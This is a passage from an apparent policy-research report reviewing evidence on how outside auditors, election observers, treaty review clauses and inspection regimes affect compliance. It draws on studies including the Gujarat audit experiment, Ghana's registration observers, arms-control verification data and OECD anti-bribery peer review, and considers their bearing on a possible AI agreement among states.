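The most informative experiment on outside monitors involved factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The plants normally choose and pay their own auditors, often for less than the measurements cost to take. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at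 random.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

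Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limits by about 29 percentage points. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

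About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they gave reasons to think those readings were genuine.

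The share of readings within the legal limits rose by 2.7 percentage points from a base of 57 per cent, which could easily be chance. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly the ones furthest over the limit, and many of them probably remained over it. A plant that cuts its discharge from twelve times the limit to six times is still breaking the law, but the river is cleaner. The new audits were thus effective in the sense used earlier, although compliance hardly changed.

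The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains the pattern. When its inspectors found readings up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. The dirtiest plants therefore had much more to fear from accurate reports than plants slightly over the limit did.

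The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got the same package. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another; for instance, occasional re-checks would do little if a plant could still hire an auditor known for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which fits the theoretical claim that monitors should gain from disclosure, but the timing of the bonuses was not randomized. The comparison group also had outside auditors, so the experiment shows the value of making an outside monitor independent of those it checks, but not how much a monitor achieves compared with having none.

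### Observers at polling stations

Election observers are closer to a treaty's monitors in that they can usually only watch and report. *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde 2007) uses a natural experiment from Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which an international mission assigned observers to polling stations approximately at random. According to a passage that the political science site Good Authority quotes, the incumbent's average first-round vote share was 6 per cent lower at the stations with observers. He fell only 0.52 per cent short of avoiding a second round, so the observers may have caused the second round.

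The lower vote share is not direct proof that the observers prevented fraud. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* cautions that their presence could have influenced the result indirectly. Comparing stations with and without observers can also mislead if fraud moves from one to the other. Suppose two polling stations would each have had 100 false votes, but an observer at the first causes a party to move 50 of them to the second. The stations then have 50 and 150 false votes, a difference of 100, although the total has not changed. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* (2018) notes that officials may predict where observers will go and commit fraud elsewhere. They often have many unobserved stations to choose from. One experiment in Moscow placed observers at 156 of the city's 3,164 polling stations.

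Ichino and Schündeln (2012) designed the study in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* to detect whether irregularities moved elsewhere. They studied voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election, when the electoral commission expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. A party that wants to add false votes on election day first needs extra names on the register, and parties in Ghana often drive supporters to registration centres in vans and buses.

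The experiment covered 868 electoral areas in 39 constituencies. Thirteen constituencies, chosen at random, received observers from a Ghanaian coalition of civil society groups. The observers made unannounced visits to about a quarter of the areas in those constituencies, also chosen at random. The outcome measured was growth in registered voters since 2004, which averaged about 26 per cent. The two random selections let the researchers compare areas with observers, nearby areas without them, and constituencies that had none. The table shows the estimated growth in each kind of area compared with constituencies that had no observers.

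| Area | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Observers assigned, no other observed area within 5 km | −7.6 |
| Observers assigned, one other observed area within 5 km | −5.9 |
| No observers, no observed area within 5 km | −4.1 |
| No observers, one observed area within 5 km | −1.4 |

Sending observers to an area lowered registration growth there by a further 3.5 points, but growth in an area without observers rose by 2.7 points for each observed area within 5 kilometres. This is the clearest experimental evidence of displacement. Ichino and Schündeln considered whether observers had lowered growth only by making officials stricter. Officials reported asking for identification about equally often in areas with and without observers (roughly 60 and 56 per cent), and strictness at one centre would hardly explain extra registrations at the next.

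The observers still seem to have reduced registration overall. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the 13 constituencies had about 4,600 fewer registrations than they would have had without observers. They extrapolate this to 87,000 nationwide, with strong reservations because their constituencies were not a representative sample. That would be only about 4 per cent of that year's new registrations, but more than the margin of under 50,000 votes that decided the presidency.

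The overall reduction depends heavily on the 4.1-point fall across constituencies with observers. Party agents there perhaps thought someone might be watching anywhere. That estimate is less certain than the local ones, since chance alone would produce an effect as large about 9 times in 100. Without the constituency-wide fall, observers could have caused a net increase, because areas in the study typically had about three others within 5 kilometres, and an observed area that lost 3.5 points could have added 2.7 points to each of three neighbours.

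According to EGAP's *Brief 11*, researchers studied the problem again at Ghana's 2012 election, assigning 1,000 of the same coalition's 4,000 observers so that the density of coverage varied between constituencies. *Electoral Fraud or Violence* uses that experiment to examine how spillovers differ between fraud and violence and with local political conditions. A treaty agency that can visit only some sites would also need to know how spillovers vary, since the density of its visits may determine whether it deters misconduct or moves it elsewhere.

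### From students, factories and parties to states

None of these experiments involved governments under a treaty, and some are further from that case than others.

| Experiment | Stakes | Players | Authority above them | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg | At most €38.50 | Five students | None | One paid game |
| Lippert and Tremewan | Earnings in the game | Two | None, but either can veto | Twenty rounds |
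| Duflo and colleagues | Fines, closure, loss of power supply | 473 plants | State regulator | Two years |
| Hyde | The presidency | Rival candidates | National authorities | One election |
| Ichino and Schündeln | Control of the government | Two main parties | Electoral commission, rare prosecutions | 13-day registration |

The Gujarat results depend the most on having an authority above the participants. The regulator could order plants to accept an auditor they had not chosen, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. States would have to consent to such an auditor when they negotiated the agreement. If they did, secure pay and random re-checks should help an inspector report truthfully on a government as well as on a textile mill, although governments can offer larger bribes and make worse threats.

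The fall in pollution is harder to apply to treaties. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to respond only if truthful reports would cost them more than cleaning up. If a treaty agency's reports have no consequences, it might obtain accurate figures without changing conduct. The Ghanaian study is more encouraging. Its observers could not intervene, and the authorities almost never prosecuted false registration, but political parties still avoided the observers, presumably because they feared scandal or a legal challenge. Governments that care about their reputation may react similarly.

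The low stakes in the laboratory could bias the results in either direction. A bad grade does little harm to a student whom the others know only by a letter, while a government that others criticise by name may lose standing with allies and voters. But a government can also gain far more from a breach than a student who keeps a handful of chips. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the temptation to leave the effort to others generally grows with group size, so their result may be optimistic for a worldwide climate treaty. An agreement among the few states with leading AI developers would be closer in size to the groups in their experiment.

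The students played for money only once, so a bad grade could not harm later dealings. An annual review may have more effect on states that must go on working together. Monitoring can also weaken over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges that re-checked the auditors might eventually begin to collude with them, and two years was too short to find out.

### What the experiments establish together

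Exposure seems to change behaviour mainly when it has consequences. The students in Magdeburg already knew who had broken a pledge, and grades added little to that knowledge. In Gujarat, the plants most likely to face heavy penalties cut their pollution most. The Gujarat experiment also gives good reason not to let those being checked choose or pay their monitors, which bears on who should appoint evaluators under an AI agreement. The Ghanaian results are a warning to any agency with limited access, because conduct may improve more at the places it visits than it does overall.

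No experiment tested whether a review clause or an outside agency improves compliance by states. None supplied a joint review with an independent agency's findings, although in theory the two should work well together, and none compared meetings every year with meetings every five years. Participants also had to accept terms set by someone else, whereas governments can demand weaker inspection or refuse to sign. An experiment that begins once the monitors are in place cannot measure how often governments would do either.

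## Statistical comparisons across many agreements

In the experiments, researchers decided who would face a review or an outside monitor. Governments make that choice themselves when they negotiate, so studying their choices requires comparing real agreements. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) estimates that some 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties were in effect. Researchers have coded a few hundred treaties clause by clause, but most of this work shows what states agreed to rather than whether they complied.

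### How often states provide for monitoring

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from those registered with the United Nations. A random sample is useful because the famous treaties are not typical. The average agreement in the sample does not set up an intergovernmental body. Koremenos (2016) reports in *(Re)discovering the continent* that just over half of the agreements have a monitoring provision. That figure includes self-reporting, so monitoring by an outside agency must be less common. Outside monitoring is more common in disarmament, where about 63 per cent of agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

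Koremenos argues that states fit monitoring clauses to the problem they face. Two countries setting a technical standard may disagree about which one to use, but once they have chosen, neither gains by departing from it, so a monitor would have little to do. When countries agree to cut pollution, each would prefer to let the others make the cuts. If they also cannot see what the others are doing, they have reason to pay for monitoring.

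To test this idea, Koremenos had one group of coders judge what problems each agreement had to solve and a different group answer more than 500 questions about its design (Koremenos 2009, *The Continent of International Law*). Uncertainty about whether partners were complying affected more than half of the human rights agreements but few of the economic ones. Almost half of the agreements mention an actor other than a state, most often an intergovernmental organisation. Private organisations appear in about 20 per cent of human rights agreements and hardly ever in the other fields.

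These counts cover only the texts of agreements, and states do a good deal of checking that no text mentions. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010), an earlier study of nearly 200 agreements, borrowed a distinction from research on how the US Congress supervises government departments. It separates "police patrols", in which a central body regularly searches for violations, as the IAEA does, from "fire alarms", in which private parties complain when something goes wrong. For example, the investment treaty between the United States and El Salvador lets a company take a dispute about compliance to arbitration. States also use national technical means, which most treaties do not mention.

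Reviews can also take place without a review clause, so a study that codes only the treaties would miss them. Koremenos and Raustiala recall a large project on environmental agreements, in which Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff found that much of the reviewing happened outside the formal legal structure. For example, the commission that deals with pollution in the Baltic Sea reviewed how states carried out commitments they had made in another organisation under another legal instrument.

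Such omissions make joint review look less effective than it is. Suppose that joint review raises compliance by 15 percentage points, and that a third of the agreements with no review clause hold reviews anyway. Even if the agreements are otherwise alike, compliance will be only 10 points higher among those with the clause. A clause may also require meetings that nobody holds, so that a review is recorded where none took place.

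### Who inspects in arms control

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University maintains a database of arms control agreements that records inspections in more detail. It holds the agreements that Wan and colleagues sorted into four levels of oversight. They also found that states concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

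The recent analyses of this database are preliminary. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, they came from a two-day online research sprint in April 2026 with more than 20 teams. The teams published short posts, so their simple counts deserve more confidence than their explanations.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms, such as a right to inspect a certain type of base, in 31 agreements. Its percentages correspond to the following numbers of mechanisms.

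| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 | 20 |
| An international body inspects | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

Parties therefore inspect each other under almost four-fifths of the mechanisms, and outside agencies are common only in multilateral agreements. About ten of the 18 multilateral mechanisms in the second row use a body the treaty created, and the rest use an existing one. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, give a practical reason for the pattern: two states can organise inspections of each other, but hundreds could not easily arrange all the mutual inspections they would need. They also expect a neutral body's findings to be harder to dismiss as political.

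These counts are of mechanisms rather than treaties, so a treaty with twelve kinds of inspection counts twelve times. The 58 bilateral mechanisms may therefore reflect the habits of a few pairs of negotiators, above all the American and Soviet ones, more than a general rule about bilateral agreements. Leklem and Maheshwari attribute the same 99 mechanisms to 33 treaties instead of 31, and neither team explains this small discrepancy.

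Outside agencies seem to get the more confrontational work. A challenge inspection is a visit that a state can demand when it suspects a breach. According to Chennery and colleagues, international bodies are responsible for nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms in the data, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. States may prefer a neutral inspector when the visit amounts to an accusation, or the reason may be that challenge inspections belong mainly to multilateral treaties, where international bodies are common anyway. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they do not show how often states demanded inspections. Leklem and Maheshwari say that states have tended not to invoke formal challenges against violators backed by a great power.

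*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives each agreement a verification score from 0 to 100, based on six weighted features. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Automatic triggering of inspections and coverage of a weapon's life cycle each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspector and provisions on national technical means have lower weights. Some of the results are below.

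| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet strategic weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scores near the bottom. Miars and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand thorough inspection of the other because they had similar capabilities and similar reasons to want inspection.

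The ranking depends on weights that the team chose and that readers can change in an online tool. Giving more weight to independent inspectors would lower the ranking of the American-Soviet treaties. None of the six features is whether the parties meet to review the agreement, so a treaty would get no credit for an excellent annual review.

High scores have not kept agreements in force, either. START I expired in 2009 and New START in 2026, the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and the United States withdrew from the agreement with Iran. Two of these treaties had end dates, and all four agreements dealt with nuclear weapons and governments that distrusted one another, which is why the negotiators wanted so much verification. Their endings therefore do not show that intensive verification destroys agreements. The same difficulty affects any comparison between agreements with and without a given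 clause.

### How selection can reverse a result

Suppose that states conclude 100 agreements, of which 60 are easy to comply with and 40 are hard. States comply with 90 per cent of the easy agreements whether or not there is a monitoring clause. They comply with 65 per cent of the hard agreements that have a clause and 50 per cent of those that do not. Negotiators can roughly predict which agreements will be hard, so they put the clause in 30 of the hard agreements and only ten of the easy ones.

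| | Easy agreements kept | Hard agreements kept | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the clause | 9 of 10 | 19.5 of 30 | 28.5 of 40 (71%) |
| Without the clause | 45 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 50 of 60 (83%) |

(The half agreement is an average.) Monitoring kept states from breaking four or five agreements, but a researcher who compared the two rows would find compliance 12 points lower where there was monitoring and might conclude that monitoring does harm.

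Selection can also make the clause look more effective than it is. Suppose governments accept the clause when they expect to comply easily, so it appears in 50 of the easy agreements and ten of the hard ones. Compliance is then 86 per cent with the clause and 60 per cent without it, a gap of 26 points. But the clause led to compliance in only one or two of the 60 agreements that include it, and the gap would still be 23 points if it had no effect at all.

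Both patterns are plausible. Koremenos (2011) says that one reason states leave a provision out is that the situation does not call for it. This would concentrate monitoring in agreements where compliance is hard and make it look less effective than it is. Guzman argues that states resist monitoring when they fear they may be the ones in breach, which would concentrate monitoring in agreements where compliance is easy and make it look more effective than it is. A researcher therefore cannot assume that an estimate is too low or too high without knowing how states came to include monitoring in the agreements studied.

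The usual remedy is to compare hard agreements with other hard ones, and easy agreements with other easy ones. If researchers could observe difficulty directly, this would show an effect of 15 points among the hard agreements and none among the easy ones. But they have to infer difficulty from such things as the treaty's subject, the number of parties and the history between them.

If the researcher's classification were right four times in five, the group labelled "hard" in the first example would include some easy agreements, most of them without the clause. Compliance would be 67 per cent with the clause and 72 per cent without it in the "hard" group, and 79 per cent with it and 88 per cent without it in the "easy" group. Monitoring would still appear to reduce compliance in both groups, even after controlling for difficulty with a fairly good measure.

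Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's point that shallow treaties are easy to keep is a version of this problem. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes Downs and colleagues' example of a plan to protect the Mediterranean. The negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. A study that measured only compliance might have counted the plan as a success, because it contained hardly anything to violate.

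Comparisons of compliance rates also leave out any effect monitoring has on whether states make agreements at all. Koremenos argues that states often will not ratify an agreement without the right provisions. If so, part of the value of monitoring lies in agreements that would not otherwise exist. Suppose that without monitoring clauses states would conclude only the 60 easy agreements and ten of the hard ones, and would keep 59 of the 70, or 84 per cent. With monitoring available, they also conclude the other 30 hard agreements and keep 65 per cent of those. The overall rate falls to about 79 per cent, but states now keep 78 or 79 agreements instead of 59.

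### Do treaties change states or only sort them?

Political scientists have debated this problem most directly over the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its rules promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the article imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the commitment mainly "screened" states and did little to "constrain" them, because the governments that accepted it were mostly those already prepared to give up restrictions.

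Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered by matching governments that had made the commitment with similar ones that had not, and comparing their later conduct. They concluded that treaties do both, according to *New View on Treaty Effects*, PoliSciData's summary of their paper. That conclusion is reasonable, but matching only removes differences that the researcher can measure. For example, a finance minister may accept Article VIII because of a private decision to open the economy, which the data may not show.

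Simmons's review notes that almost all studies of how treaties affect states face selection problems, both in who ratifies and in what the treaty contains, and it calls the available remedies highly imperfect. Studies that treat ratification as the cause also assume that the treaty doesn't affect states outside it. If those states adopt its standards anyway, the comparison understates what the treaty achieved. Studies that look only at the parties avoid this assumption but cannot show how the parties would have behaved without a treaty.

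A monitoring clause could both screen out states that would cheat and constrain those that join. Some governments will refuse a treaty with inspections because they plan to cheat. Their absence improves the compliance record without changing anyone's conduct, though it gives the remaining parties useful information about whom to trust. Other governments sign and then behave better because inspectors may come. An agreement that needs a particular state to take part gains little from a clause that only keeps that state out.

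### The largest pooled estimate

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis on treaties. It screened about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties quantitatively. It then combined the results of the 82 better ones statistically.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some studies found the opposite of what a treaty intended, such as an association between the Convention on the Rights of the Child and increases in child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign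 human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they expect few consequences if they break them.

The team also asked whether treaties outside trade and finance worked better if they had a mechanism for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement. Poirier, one of the researchers, told the science magazine Nautilus that an enforcement mechanism provides for a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. The policy summary lists financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Oversight is closest to monitoring by an outside agency and transparency is closest to self-reporting, but none of the four mechanisms corresponds to joint review.

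| Mechanism | Associated with greater effectiveness? |
|---|---|
| Complaint | No |
| Oversight | No |
| Transparency | No |
| Enforcement | Yes |

This is the broadest statistical evidence on outside monitoring, and it is discouraging. It fits the enforcement view and resembles the result in Gujarat, where the plants with most to fear from the regulator responded most. The team planned the comparison by enforcement before it saw the results, so the finding is less likely to be an accident of looking at many features. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, listed enforcement among the features to examine, but it used the word more loosely, counting public "naming and shaming" as well as fines and legal penalties.

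The table does not prove that oversight is useless. The meta-analysis measures effectiveness, not compliance, so it would not count inspectors' success in getting every party to keep a shallow promise. The oversight category is also very broad. It could include both a committee that reads governments' reports once every few years and an agency with its own inspectors and cameras. If the committee does nothing and the agency does a lot, the average effect for the category may well be close to zero.

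The difference between "yes" and "no" may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that oversight improved outcomes by 0.2 units, give or take 0.25, and enforcement by 0.3, give or take 0.25. Only the effect of enforcement would be statistically significant by the usual test, because its range excludes zero, but the two estimates would be almost the same. To show that enforcement works better than oversight, the researchers would have to test the difference between them.

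The method of pooling can indicate that an effect exists, but it also makes it hard to know how large the effect is. The 82 studies measured very different things, from child labour to migration, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). This puts all the results on one scale, but more data tends to reduce the standard error and so raise the Z-statistic, even when the effect is the same size. If two studies both find that a treaty cut pollution by 10 per cent, but one has a standard error of 5 points and the other 2.5, their Z-statistics are 2 and 4.

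Selection affects these results as well, because states choose which enforcement clauses to accept. They may accept sanctions mainly where they expect to comply, and add oversight where they expect trouble. Either tendency would widen the measured gap between the two mechanisms. Poirier and Hoffman advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The evidence does not support such a firm recommendation, and they also call for research on when each mechanism works.

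Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries, and thinks their members may be more alike or feel more accountable to one another. This is encouraging for agreements among a few states, although a small group of like-minded states may have needed little persuading.

Effects were also larger when studies measured them from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation and the social pressure around it may matter more than the legal process that follows. A review held a year after entry into force could have caused a change at signature only if governments changed their behavior because they knew the review was coming. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case neither the negotiation nor the review caused the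 change.

### Border settlements, rivers and ceasefires

Studies limited to one kind of agreement compare more similar cases. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements*, examined attempts to settle disputes between states over territory, maritime zones and rivers. They found that states were most likely to carry out a settlement when an international institution had reached it through a binding procedure, such as arbitration or a court ruling. This suggests that outside bodies can improve compliance, but these institutions decided the disputes rather than monitoring compliance afterwards. The selection problem in research on international rulings also applies here.

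The case for monitoring is stronger for shared rivers, because a downstream country often cannot tell whether low water is due to drought or to its neighbour's dam. *Weathering Climate Change* (Tir and Stinnett, 2012) found that water scarcity raises the risk of military conflict between countries that share a river, and that treaties with stronger institutions offset some of this risk. The study measured institutional strength by four features: joint monitoring, procedures for resolving conflict, enforcement, and delegation to an intergovernmental organisation. Treaties often combine these features, so the study is better evidence for their combined effect than for the effect of any one of them. It also measured military conflict rather than compliance, and states can break a water treaty for years without fighting.

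The evidence from ceasefires is the most closely related to the two clauses. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna studied how long peace lasted after wars between states. She controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, such as how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. The measures that helped included joint commissions for resolving disputes, peacekeepers, demilitarised zones and explicit third-party guarantees.

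A joint commission resembles a joint review in that the former enemies have to meet and explain their conduct. But a commission can deal with a shooting incident within days, whereas a review may be months away, and some of the commission's benefit could come from that speed. Peacekeepers are outside monitors, but they may also stand between the armies, which an inspection agency does not do. The finding is therefore encouraging for both clauses, though it does not show that an annual meeting or a visiting inspector would have the same effect.

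*Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords* (Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty, 2017) compared 34 comprehensive accords and found that the parties carried out more of an accord if it had safeguards built in. These safeguards were verification, procedures for resolving disputes, and transitional power-sharing. Civil wars are a demanding test because rebels usually have to disarm and then depend on the government to keep its side of the bargain. An outside verifier can reassure them before they disarm. The parties to most other treaties keep their own means of protection, so reassurance may matter less to them.

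Unlike the broad meta-analysis, the studies of wars suggest that commissions and outside monitors help. The results may differ because, in the studies of wars, the outcome is easier to observe and the monitoring is more intensive. It may also matter that a breach has an obvious consequence, a return to war, so a report of a violation gives the other side something to act on. None of the studies rules out the possibility that the parties that seriously intended to keep the peace were also the ones willing to set up strong institutions.

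### Do monitoring clauses keep states away?

Even a clause that improves compliance could do harm if it drove states out of the agreement and increased leakage. Bernauer and colleagues tested whether such clauses reduce participation, measured by ratification, in more than 200 environmental treaties open to all countries. They expected monitoring and enforcement to reduce ratification because governments see both as limits on their independence.

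| Feature of the treaty | Expected effect on ratification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specific obligations | Lower | Lower |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Lower | No significant effect |
| Procedures for settling disputes | Higher | Higher |
| Financial or technical assistance | Higher | Substantially higher |

Countries were thus less willing to join treaties with precise obligations, but monitoring and enforcement did not visibly deter them. They were more willing to join treaties that offered assistance. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, industrialised countries contribute to a fund that helps developing countries phase out the restricted chemicals. The appeal of assistance fits the managerial view of why states fail to comply, and it suggests a bargain in which poorer states accept monitoring in return for the means to meet their obligations.

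However, the study covers treaties only once they are open for signature, when negotiators have already removed whatever the important states would not accept. If a government objects to inspections during the talks and gets a weak reporting duty instead, it will probably ratify, and the agreement will appear in the data as a treaty with a monitoring clause and good participation. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardest problems may never be negotiated or produce a treaty.

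The result also combines monitoring with enforcement, and it comes from environmental treaties, in which inspectors seldom see anything that would help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection can expose military weaknesses, which suggests that refusals would be more common in arms control. The finding is good evidence that negotiators need not drop ordinary environmental monitoring to win ratifications, but much weaker evidence about intrusive inspection in a field where states guard secrets.

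### What a direct comparison would require

None of the comparisons above sorts agreements by how soon the parties first meet to review them. The coding by Koremenos and Raustiala comes closest to measuring outside monitoring directly, because it records who gathers information about each state's performance. But they were trying to explain why treaties differ in this respect, and did not measure compliance.

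Koremenos has made the coded agreements public, with a separate file for monitoring (Koremenos, in *Data Files*). A researcher could build on this work by adding when each agreement's first review was due, whether it was automatic, and whether the parties held it. Judging compliance with each agreement would be harder, because the agreements range from locust control to nuclear weapons and most have left little public record of how the parties behaved.

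Sample size would be another obstacle. If chance, not the negotiators, had given half of the 100 imaginary agreements the clause, states would keep 80 per cent of the agreements with the clause and 74 per cent of those without it, a true difference of six points. In a sample of 234 agreements divided equally, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.5 points, and a conventional test would detect the effect only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 770 agreements in each group.

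Studying only hard agreements, where the clause makes a difference of 15 points, would reduce the number needed to about 170 in each group. But this is still far more than the 31 or 33 arms control treaties with coded inspections, and it assumes that the clause was assigned at random. Comparing early with late reviews would require even more agreements, because only those with a review clause could be included and the date of the first meeting probably matters less than whether there is one.

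## Studies of one regime as its monitoring changed

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of comparing different agreements by studying one agreement before and after its monitoring changes. If conduct improves after the change, the improvement cannot be explained by the treaty being easy to keep, because the treaty is the same.

But trade, governments or technology may change in the same years, and the parties may tighten monitoring just when they have become more willing to comply. Researchers therefore compare the monitored group with one that the new monitoring does not cover. Suppose that 40 per cent of factories in member states dump waste before new inspections begin, and 30 per cent afterwards. Over the same years, the share in other states falls from 40 to 35 per cent, perhaps because filters have become cheaper. Researchers would then attribute only five of the ten percentage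 points to the inspections. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the inspections.

Leakage can distort these estimates, just as displaced fraud can distort studies of election observers. If dirty work moves to the other states and raises their share to 45 per cent, the estimate grows from five percentage points to fifteen. This problem is central to the regime that researchers have studied most closely in this way.

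### How states review one another's bribery laws

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, which came into force in 1999. Each party must make it a crime for its firms and citizens to bribe foreign officials. The United States had done this in 1977, and its companies complained that competitors from other countries could still pay bribes. The convention now has 46 parties. Its parties are responsible for what companies do, as they would be under an agreement on frontier AI.

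A state can pass the required law and never prosecute anyone. It even has a reason to, since prosecutions may cost its exporters contracts. The parties therefore review one another in rounds. According to the OECD (2024), a review in the third round, called Phase 3, has these steps:

1. Two other parties act as lead examiners and choose the experts who will do the work.
2. The country answers a standard questionnaire, with extra questions about weaknesses that its previous review found.
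3. The experts and OECD staff visit for about three days. They talk to magistrates, police and tax officials, and informally to business and civil society. The country need not reveal information that its own laws protect.
4. The examiners and OECD staff draft a report, and the country comments on it.
5. The Working Group on Bribery, in which all the parties sit, questions the country's officials and adopts the report with recommendations. The country can have its own views included, but it has no veto.
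6. The OECD publishes the report. Within two years, the country must explain in writing what it has done about each recommendation, and the group may also demand an oral account within one year.

The procedure is mainly a joint review, because the parties judge one another. But the visits resemble party-to-party inspection, and the OECD's permanent staff do some of the work of an outside agency, so any effect of the procedure can't be attributed to joint review alone.

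The earlier rounds covered easier questions. In Phase 1, which the original members had completed by 1999, examiners checked whether the wording of each country's laws met the convention's standard. In Phase 2, from 2002, they looked at the institutions that were supposed to apply those laws. In Phase 3, for which the group set a timetable in December 2009, they concentrated on whether countries were pursuing cases. For example, they found that only one of 28 allegations referred to the Australian police had led to a prosecution, and called this a serious concern. Joint review began early but took a decade to reach the conduct that the convention was meant to change.

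### Asking firms about bribes without making them confess

In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2017) examined whether firms from member countries bribed less once Phase 3 began. They studied foreign companies in Vietnam, where firms from member and non-member countries deal with the same officials.

Stricter monitoring makes it riskier both to pay bribes and to admit to them in a survey. When researchers asked directly about unofficial payments, the share of firms from member countries that declined to answer rose from about 26 to 33 per cent after Phase 3 began. Firms that pay bribes are presumably the most likely to decline, so answers to a direct question would have shown a fall in bribery even if the actual level had not changed.

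Jensen and Malesky used a "list experiment" to get round this. They gave a random half of the firms a list of three harmless things a company might do to obtain its registration, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half received the same list with a fourth item, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Each firm reported only how many items it had done, so nobody could tell whether a particular firm had paid. Firms with the short list reported 1.63 items on average and firms with the long list 1.88. The difference means about 25 per cent of firms had paid a bribe.

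They repeated the question in yearly surveys and compared firms that had registered in the years before 2010 with firms that registered later.

| Home country of the firm | Paid a bribe, registered before Phase 3 | Paid a bribe, registered after Phase 3 began |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the convention | About 30% | About 22% |
| Not a member | About 21% | About 27% |

After adjusting for industry, size and other firm characteristics, Jensen and Malesky estimate that bribery by firms from member countries fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to firms from non-member countries. With a standard error of 7.3 points, the likely range is about 5 to 34 points. When they also adjusted for the wealth, population and level of democracy of each firm's home country, the estimate dropped to 15.5 points and was no longer statistically significant, though they distrust that version because these features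 are so closely correlated with membership.

Most of the 19.3 points comes from a 14.4-point rise in bribery among firms from non-member countries. Bribery by members' firms fell by only about five points.

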